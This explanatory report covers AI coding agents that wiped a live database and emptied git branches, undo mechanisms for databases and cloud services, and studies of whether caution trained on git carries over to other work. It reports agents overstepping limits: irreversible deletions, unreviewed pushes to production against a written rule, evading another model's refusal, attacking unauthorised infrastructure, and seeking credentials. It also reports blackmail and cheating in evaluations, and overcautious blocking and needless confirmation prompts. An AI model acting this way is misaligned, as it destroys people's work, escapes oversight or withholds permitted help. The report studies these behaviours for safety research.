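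A July 2026 case resembles the migration example. A developer gave Claude Code, running Opus 5, broad access to a live database hosted by Supabase and asked it to fix problems in the structure and content. According to Adversa AI, the agent ran a command from Prisma, a database toolkit, and gave the live database's address as the "shadow database", a scratch database that Prisma wipes before replaying the project's migrations. The command therefore wiped the live database and rebuilt its tables without any data.

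Reports differ on how much of that data was recovered. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report from 30 July, Antipov (2026) writes that backups saved only part of it. According to the developer's final update, cited by Adversa AI, everything was back within hours, partly from backups and partly from pages that another model had recovered. Antipov may have written before that update. The database was live, but the developer described it as a low-stakes test project.

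### A revert that started a deployment

Karakun reports that Claude Code emptied two main branches in an incident that began with a unit test. The agent had written a script to clean up a build configuration file, and the test imported it. The script ran its main routine on import, so the test wrote invalid configuration to two real repositories and pushed it.

The agent tried to revert those commits in shallow clones, which contain only the latest commit. Git has no earlier commit to compare with in such a clone, so it treats the latest commit as having created every file, and reverting that commit deletes them all. The agent committed and pushed the result without looking at the diff, removing 151 files from one repository and 723 from the other.

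One of these pushes started a production deployment on Vercel, a hosting service. The build failed, so Vercel kept serving the previous version of the site. The agent later restored all the files from full clones. It also reported the incident itself, but it hadn't checked whether its pushes had triggered anything outside the repositories.

This is the one case here in which git restored everything that was lost, but the live site stayed up only because the build failed. If the empty repository had built successfully, the result could have replaced the site. Git would still have restored the files, but visitors might have found a broken site in the meantime.

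Karakun's later tests suggest that a written rule is weak protection for a branch that deploys automatically. The rule required a pull request, but when the agent read in its prompt that production was down and the team was blocked, it pushed straight to main in 2 of 7 runs. The pushes were correct reverts, but on a branch that deploys automatically, each would also have been an unreviewed deployment. A hook that git runs before every push kept main untouched in 18 further runs. The hook checks for an environment variable that the harness sets, so it also catches a push inside a script, which a hook that checks only the agent's commands would miss.

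### What a copy of the whole machine adds

A harness can save more than source files by copying the entire machine, including installed packages, running programs and local databases. *Returning to Development States* tests whether these snapshots help an agent recover from a failed attempt. One of its two researchers works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes they used, though their main result does not favour the product.

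In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, five times each, with a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run. One method used three fresh attempts. The other used one attempt, saved snapshots along the way, and started up to two new agents from a promising snapshot. The fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of 25 runs, and the snapshot method solved it in 6.

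Resuming from a snapshot worked less well than starting fresh, for several reasons. The first attempt had already used part of the budget, and the snapshot kept its mistakes along with its progress. New agents also had to work out what the previous one had been doing. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000.

The result changed when the progress was stored in a database. The researchers built a task that required a particular SQLite database stored outside the repository. They saved the machine's state partway through the task and gave new agents 200,000 tokens to finish it.

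| Starting point | Solved |
|---|---|
| The original state | 0 of 5 |
| The original state plus a git diff of the work so far | 0 of 5 |
| A snapshot of the whole machine | 4 of 5 |

The successful runs needed only 21,000 to 41,000 tokens. In the one failed run, the database was there, but the agent declared the task finished with a migration still unapplied.

The researchers designed this task to make the database matter, so the result can't show how often snapshots help in ordinary work. On one of the Terminal-Bench tasks, a git diff or a replay of the earlier commands was enough in all four runs, because the progress was almost entirely in files. The experiment still shows that a perfect record of the source can be useless when the missing state is stored elsewhere.

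The SQLite database was an ordinary file on the sandbox's disk. A snapshot of the sandbox wouldn't have included a database hosted by another company, such as the ones PocketOS and Grigorev lost.

### The counterparts of a commit

Databases and cloud services have their own ways to save a state, delay a deletion or limit damage, but none works quite like a commit.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it stops |
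|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Lets the agent cancel a group of database changes | Once the agent commits them |
| Point-in-time recovery | Rebuilds a database as it was at a chosen moment | At the end of the retention period |
| Database branch | Gives the agent a separate copy to change | Once someone changes the live database |
| Soft deletion | Keeps a deleted resource for a fixed time | At deletions inside the database |
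| Deletion protection | Makes the provider refuse a deletion | If someone with enough access turns it off |
| Plan, then apply | Lists the changes before making them | If nobody reads the list |
| Staged rollout | Sends new code to a few users first | At anything all users share, such as a database |
| Compensating action | Makes a second change that offsets the first | At effects with no opposite |

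Committing in git makes work recoverable, but committing a database transaction ends the agent's chance to simply cancel it. PostgreSQL, a popular database, allows even structural changes inside a transaction, so in the billing example the agent could have dropped the column, checked the invoices over the same connection and rolled back if the user objected. The open transaction would have blocked other users from the table until it ended, so this approach works for a quick check but not for a problem that an accountant notices the next day.

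Point-in-time recovery would have helped the next day. The database keeps a log of its changes, and an administrator can use it to rebuild the database as it was a minute before the migration. Replacing the live database with the rebuilt one would erase every order since then, so it would be better to keep the two separate and copy the tax numbers into the live one. Railway recommends combining point-in-time recovery with regular volume backups and separate exports of the data. It keeps daily volume backups for 6 days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months, so if nobody notices a loss for two months, only the monthly backups can help.

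A backup is only useful if it can be restored. Since the Terraform incident, alexeyondata has a program that builds a new database from the latest backup every night and runs a simple query on it. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, so that one `terraform destroy` can't remove the database and every backup of it.

Database branches come closest to the protection git gives code. Neon, which hosts databases for Replit's apps, can create a branch of a database as it was at any recent moment, without copying all the data. To preview an old version of an app, Replit combines a database branch from that moment with the matching git commit. Neon warns in its guide to checkpoints that restoring only the code can cause broken queries and failed migrations, as happened after the revert in the billing example. Neon typically keeps up to 7 days of history for these apps.

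Whether soft deletion applies depends heavily on which command the agent uses. When the PocketOS agent deleted the volume, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the same API eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee replied in *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

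The delay doesn't protect data deleted by a command inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a user who had lost data this way asked for the kind of rescue that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the situations were very different, because PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself. The result is much the same for the owner, but Railway's safeguards respond only when a disk is deleted, not when its contents change.

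Deletion protection and plans work only if the agent or its user heeds a refusal or a warning. Grigorev stopped the first Terraform run when he saw a strangely long list of resources to create. An hour later, the destruction ran with automatic approval. He has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that a command can turn it off. An agent that responds to a refusal with a stronger command, as Karakun's did when it forced a rejected push, might turn off the protection too.

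A staged rollout would have reduced the number of wrong invoices in the tax-rate example, because only a few customers would have used the new code before someone noticed the error. It would not have helped with the dropped column, since the old and new versions of a program normally share one database.

### Agents with undo built in

Some researchers have tried to build undo into the system that runs the agent. *GoEX* (2024), an early design, proposed letting people judge an agent's actions afterwards, as long as the system could undo them or limit the damage. It also identified the main difficulty: undo depends on how much access the system has. A system with full control of a file system or database can restore it, but one that can only send requests to an email service such as Gmail has far fewer options.

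One answer is to change the services. *NaSh* (2025) suggests that developers write an undo routine for each request a service accepts, and that the service report how long the undo remains possible. The agent would then know before its next step that it has, say, ten minutes to undo the request. This would help much only if it became common practice, and some requests still couldn't be undone.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, went further with a system of agents that repairs faults in live cloud services. It measures how bad the situation is with a severity score:

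```
severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × unhealthy machines
```

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive. Before a repair, the system records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and recalculates the score. If the score is the same or lower, the system keeps the changes. If the score is higher or the service has crashed, an undo agent undoes the commands in reverse order.

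In one example, a repair that shuts down a service, updates it and restarts it raises the severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the result. If the update contains a bad program, the severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and the system returns to its starting state, where the severity is 15. The severity can therefore never be higher at the end of a repair than at the start.

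This guarantee depends on the undo restoring the earlier state exactly. To make that more likely, STRATUS allows only actions that have an undo. It replaces some destructive actions with safer ones, for example moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it, and rejects others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that exact undo is difficult when a change affects an application's own data or an outside service.

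The severity score may also miss lost data. If a repair deleted last year's invoices, no machine would become unhealthy and there might be no alert, so the system would keep the change. To catch this, someone would have to add a check that counts the billing program's records.

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are all much weaker than current models, so the advantage may be different now. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence for practices of this kind comes mainly from test systems and code repositories, and very little comes from production.

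*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a newer system that covers a hosted database as well as the local machine. It combines snapshots of a sandbox with a record of how to reverse each change to the database. If an agent changes the tax rate of 300 customers, for example, Planarian saves the 300 original rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected, all in one transaction. To roll back, it reverses the database changes from latest to earliest and then restores the sandbox, so that the files and the database match again. It rejects requests that it can't reverse.

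Planarian added only 1–3% to completion times in system and database administration tasks. But the prototype handles only database requests, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data in the meantime. Customers constantly change data in a live billing system, and restoring an old row could erase a customer's new address. Planarian also can't undo requests that don't pass through it. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found to call Railway directly, so Planarian's sandbox would have had to block that call because Planarian couldn't have reversed it.

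The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the agent systems it covers. Systems that can undo an outside effect, such as a payment, are rarer than those that can restore an agent's memory or a partly finished job.

Going back to an earlier state can also cause new damage. Suppose the agent charges a customer, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the harness restores a checkpoint from before the charge. The restored agent has no record of the charge, so it charges the customer again. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from ordinary success at a task. In its trials, simply repeating a request after a lost reply duplicated the effect 53% of the time, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026). UndoBench uses only 12 groups of tasks and one fault per run, so the exact rate may not carry over to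 real work.

The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. In LIMBO, another benchmark cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, putting a key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Keys are less reliable for agents than for ordinary software, because the model rewrites the request each time and a key derived from the new version may not match. The paper also compares the recovery systems published in 2026 and finds that all of them still have to work out which effects have already reached outside services.

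### What nothing undoes

An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, but it can't make the recipients forget the first one. The best protection is to delay sending. Cordon, one of the systems in that comparison, holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks the whole set before releasing any. A person could use that delay to stop a batch of wrong invoices, but once the invoices are sent, Cordon can't undo them any more than git can.

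Leaked data is similar. The owner of an exposed password can change it, which makes the leaked copy useless, but a customer can't simply replace their medical history or home address. Deleting the file or rewriting the repository's history doesn't remove copies that other people have already made.

Money spent by mistake can't always be recovered. A shop can refund a wrong charge, but *NaSh* notes that a cloud company may let a user undo an action without refunding the payment for it. If an agent starts a hundred large servers by mistake, the user can shut them down within the hour and still owe for that hour. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds the example of physical harm caused by an agent that controls a robot. It also warns that people may watch their agents less carefully if they expect to be able to undo mistakes.

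Lost time can't be restored either. Grigorev's students got all their work back, but they were without their course platform for about a day. PocketOS also recovered its database, but only after car rental firms had spent a Saturday morning with customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

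## Does being careful with git make an agent careful elsewhere?

An agent that has learned to commit before a risky edit might also learn to back up a database before a risky migration, where git can't restore a dropped column. No known public experiment has trained a model only on the git habit and then measured how careful it is in other work. Indirect evidence suggests that care carries over when training rewards good judgement, but much less when it rewards one behaviour in one kind of situation.

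### Three hypotheses

Suppose a developer rewards a model for keeping source files recoverable, and the model later has to drop the `tax_id` column from the live billing database.

Training on git might have taught the agent to care more generally about whether its actions can be undone. It would then notice that git holds none of the tax numbers, and it would make a backup or ask first, even though it never saw a database in training. If so, losses should fall in every kind of system.

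The training might instead have taught a narrow response to familiar commands. The agent would then commit before `git reset --hard`, because rollouts with that sequence scored well, but run `DROP COLUMN` as readily as before. It should lose less work in git tasks and the same amount elsewhere. It might not even lose fewer source files when the danger is unfamiliar, such as a Python script that empties them.

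The training might instead have made the agent bolder. In training, almost nothing the agent did after a commit could lower its reward, so it might commit a migration script, treat the work as saved, and run the script. If so, the agent should lose fewer source files but cause more losses elsewhere, especially just after a commit.

Each hypothesis could be partly true. An agent might extend its habit to a local SQLite file, which it can copy like any other file, but still send a thousand emails without stopping to check them.

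### What OpenAI's models suggest

GPT-5.6 Sol usually avoided overwriting changes, but it went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. This is only weak evidence that an agent can be careful in one way without being careful in the other, because Sol was also slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites.

Comparing the GPT-5.6 models with one another is more informative. Sol was clearly better than Luna at leaving a user's edits alone (0.83 against 0.73). But in the workplace tests without a confirmation policy, Sol took slightly more destructive actions than Luna and had nearly as many bad outcomes overall. If a general concern for what can be undone explained both results, Sol should have had an advantage in both tests. Three models of different sizes can't settle the question, but these results don't support that explanation.

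OpenAI also tested whether its models ask for confirmation during computer use when a policy requires it. Sol scored 0.93 in the general category, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.94. Sol was thus about as good at asking for required confirmation, but it was worse at staying within the user's request in coding sessions. OpenAI attributes such overreach partly to models assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. An agent with that assumption could learn that it must not overwrite a user's edits without learning to be careful with databases.

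GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that an agent trained to be careful in some situations can be careful in others. OpenAI trained Astra on broad principles and penalised unauthorised actions, then tested it in situations it had not been specifically trained for, alongside a comparison model, Sol. In one test, a second model had just refused to let the agent run a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of attempts, and Astra never did. In another, the models faced extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier answer planted in nearby infrastructure that they had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra in none.

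Astra wasn't better than Sol at everything. OpenAI's monitor flagged it more often for searching for credentials. OpenAI also changed Astra's training in many ways at once, from the pre-training data to the grading. The results are good evidence that broad training helps in unfamiliar situations, but they can't show what training on git alone would do.

### Does narrow training generalise?

OpenAI has run a relevant controlled experiment in another field. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same amount of computing power. For one of them, they replaced 5% of the ordinary training data with conversations about health and rewarded "beneficial" behaviour there, such as honesty, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk.

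The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. In one test, where coding tasks were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. It did significantly worse on one of the 19 tests.

The researchers also ran a control on a related model, which they had trained on conversations from many fields. They kept the conversations but changed the reward to general helpfulness, and none of the improvements they checked remained significant. The model had evidently learned from what the graders rewarded, not just from seeing the situations. A developer who adds git accidents to the training data but still grades only the final tests should therefore expect little improvement.

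This is encouraging for the hypothesis of general concern, but the analogy has a weakness. Although the health data covered a single field, the reward was for broad traits that matter in any field, whereas a reward for not overwriting a user's edits covers one behaviour in one field.

Anthropic's experience is closer to that case. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking unethical actions, such as blackmail, in invented scenarios where those actions would serve its goal. They first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

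A third dataset left out such scenarios and instead showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. Training on it matched the best result from the near-copies with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. Training on the near-copies had not improved behaviour on held-out audits.

A git reward that counts lost lines resembles the near-copies much more than the advice. It can teach the agent to save before a reset without teaching it why the user would mind losing work. If Anthropic's result applies here, developers should also train the agent to explain what a command would destroy and who could restore it. The result may not apply, because most of these experiments trained the model to imitate transcripts, and blackmail is very different from a careless `git clean`. However, Anthropic says it has used the same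 scenarios in reinforcement learning with similar effects.

A model can also learn to be careful in conversation without becoming careful in its actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This isn't inevitable, since the effects of training on Kutasov and colleagues' advice data did carry over to actions. Training on git would avoid this particular problem, because the agent already learns by running commands.

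Bad habits can spread too. Jagadeesh and colleagues based their question on earlier findings that models trained to write insecure code began to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Rewarding agents for passing tests after they have erased someone's work may also make them careless in other tasks, though nobody has tested this. If it does, removing those rewards could help beyond git even if the new habit of being careful with git doesn't carry over to other tasks.

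### Does a saved copy make an agent bolder?

People may take more risks when something protects them. Economists call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety regulation. On this view, drivers with seat belts or better brakes drive less carefully and so lose some or all of the safety benefit. The size of the effect is still disputed, even for cars.

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply the idea to agents but focus mainly on developers. If mistakes are easy to undo, a developer may let the agent guess more often and ask less. The developer gets a smoother product, while other people bear the consequences when the agent fails. They call this a hypothesis and say nobody has measured it in agents.

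A model becomes bolder only if its training or instructions push it that way, unlike a driver, who may speed up out of a liking for arriving early. Both training and instructions could have this effect. OpenDev's prompt, for instance, instructs the agent to take local, reversible actions freely.

Some extra boldness is sensible. Suppose an agent should act without asking whenever

```
p × (1 − r) × L < c
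```

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the time lost if it is, r is the share of that loss a saved copy can restore, and c is the time it costs to ask. With p at 5%, L at 100 minutes and c at 2 minutes, an agent with no saved copy expects to lose 5 minutes and should ask. If a commit can restore 90% of the loss, the expected loss falls to half a minute and the agent should go ahead.

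For the files in the commit, the agent would have to make more than ten times as many mistakes before users were worse off than without it, so a complete Peltzman effect seems unlikely there. But the commit restores none of the database, so r is still 0 for the migration and the agent should still ask. If it uses r = 90% for both, users lose the full 100 minutes for every additional mistake in the database. The danger depends more on whether the agent knows what the commit covers than on how bold it is.

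### Can agents tell what is reversible?

Models run many commands that they can identify as dangerous. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built three tests from 328 risky situations. Models identified the danger more than 98% of the time when asked about a risky action in general terms, and 60–88% of the time when shown the record of an agent taking it. They acted safely only 5–26% of the time when placed in the agent's position.

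The situations came from runs that had already gone wrong, and only a perfect safety score counted as a pass, so these rates would be far too pessimistic for ordinary work. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 among the newest. The gap is still informative because the models already had the knowledge. Adding a safety prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 18.3% to 55.2%, and having the same model check a general description of each proposed action raised it to 79.6%. Training on git might help in a similar way if it taught agents to stop and check, even without teaching them anything new about databases.

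*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that covers both git and live systems. It has 69 kinds of task for Claude Code, Codex and the open-source agent OpenCode. Eight are repository tasks, such as dropping an old stash or removing a worktree, and 15 involve deployments and infrastructure. Each task has 32 versions of its instruction, some clear and some vague. Half the versions place the action on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

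This made the agents only slightly less likely to act. The target was often unclear; had it been clear, a careful agent might reasonably have acted in both settings. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Actions that went too far were concentrated in the deployment and infrastructure tasks. Caution that applies only to git would produce this pattern, but those tasks may simply be easier to get wrong.

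Agents may also respond more to explicit warnings than to the danger itself. In a small test in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro held back in all seven cases when a document contained an explicit warning, and in none when the document stated the same facts plainly. GPT-5.4 held back 95% of the time with the warning and 48% without it. The effect did not appear consistently in the study's other setting, so it may be limited to certain tasks. A database rarely comes with a warning that its only backup is three months old, so an agent that relies on such warnings would miss many of the worst cases.

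Even people who study reversibility find it hard to label. *Can You Undo It?* sorts 536 tools into five classes, from harmless to irreversible. When one of its two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the project's own draft labels and 67 were stricter. This shows how much a rating depends on what counts as an effect, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because the reviewer mostly approved ratings that the AI had proposed.

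The experiments in the same paper explain part of the difficulty. The draft labels mark a git commit as fully reversible because a soft reset removes it. But if a merge was in progress at the time of the commit, the reset doesn't restore the record of the merge. Similarly, dropping a newly created database table makes the database look exactly as it did before, but also deletes any rows somebody else has added in the meantime. An agent therefore can't tell from a command's name whether its effects can be undone. It has to check the current state, as it should before a hard reset, and this habit is the part of git training most likely to be useful elsewhere.

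### The cost of too much caution

An agent that treated every action as irreversible would lose less work but also get less done. *POLAR*'s block on hard-to-reverse tool calls improved average task scores in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Small models often scored higher on airline bookings with the block, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on those tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. These scores don't count any harm the block prevented, so it may sometimes have been worthwhile even where scores fell.

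Asking users to approve an action instead of blocking it takes up their attention. *Can You Undo It?* replayed 1,209 recorded runs that contained no attack. A simple rule that separated reading from writing would have interrupted each run about 1.6 times on average, and a more complex guard would have interrupted slightly more often. Users already tire of permission prompts, so an agent that asks twice as often could leave them less protected if they turn the prompts off.

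An agent fails OpenAI's "Confirmation Consent" test if it asks for permission when the task is clear and no policy requires it to ask. The GPT-5.6 card uses the test to check whether a monitor can detect these needless questions, but doesn't report how often they occur. The nearest published figure is from Jagadeesh and colleagues, whose model trained on many fields refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%.

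A commit takes seconds and, unlike a question, needs no attention from the user, so a git habit could grow quite strong before it annoyed anyone. But a full backup of a large live database may take an hour and need somebody's permission. An agent that applied its git habit there without adjusting it might stop too often or fill a disk with copies.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Ability to hold back was largely independent of general skill at the tasks, so more capable models won't necessarily be better at it. Some agents cancelled a flight and declined to continue only after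 noticing that they couldn't rebook it.

### An experiment that would separate the hypotheses

A developer could adapt Jagadeesh and colleagues' design. Four copies of one model would receive the same amount of training, with 95% of the data identical. The remaining 5% would differ:

1. Ordinary coding tasks, as a baseline.
2. Tasks with a simulated user and uncommitted work, graded only on the final tests.
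3. The same tasks, graded also on whether every lost version is recoverable.
4. The same tasks and grading as in the third copy, with a further reward for correctly explaining what each risky command would destroy.

Comparing the second and third copies would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. The fourth would test whether Anthropic's finding about reasons applies to git. For all four copies, the 5% would include no databases, cloud services or email accounts, and the training harness would take no snapshots that made the habit unnecessary.

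The developer would then test all four in a new harness, with no instructions about saving. Tasks would come in pairs, as in *AgentAbstain*. In one version, for example, the billing database has a recent backup that the agent can check, and the agent should drop the column. In the other, the backup is missing the table that contains the column, so the agent should make a backup or ask first.

Testing the boldness hypothesis requires one more comparison. Each database task would start just before the risky step, once with a history in which the agent has committed its source files and once without that commit. The commit doesn't protect the database, so it should not change how the agent handles the risky step.

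| Measurement, compared with the second copy | General concern | Narrow response | Boldness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from familiar git commands | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Losses of source files through unfamiliar scripts | Fall | Little change | Fall only if the agent has committed |
| Losses in databases and cloud services | Fall | Little change | Rise |
| Effect of an irrelevant commit on database losses | None | None | More losses |

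Averaging the results with and without the commit could hide the boldness. Suppose the second copy damages the database in 10% of attempts without the commit and 11% with it, while the third does so in 6% and 12%. The third copy looks safer on average, at 9% against 10.5%. But the commit raises its damage rate by 6 points, compared with only 1 point for the second copy, so git training has made it respond to a safeguard that doesn't apply.

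The experiment would need to be fairly large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in database losses from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 independent attempts per copy. Detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200. The developer should also repeat the training several times, because two runs with the same data can produce models that behave differently, and more test attempts on the same models can't correct for that.
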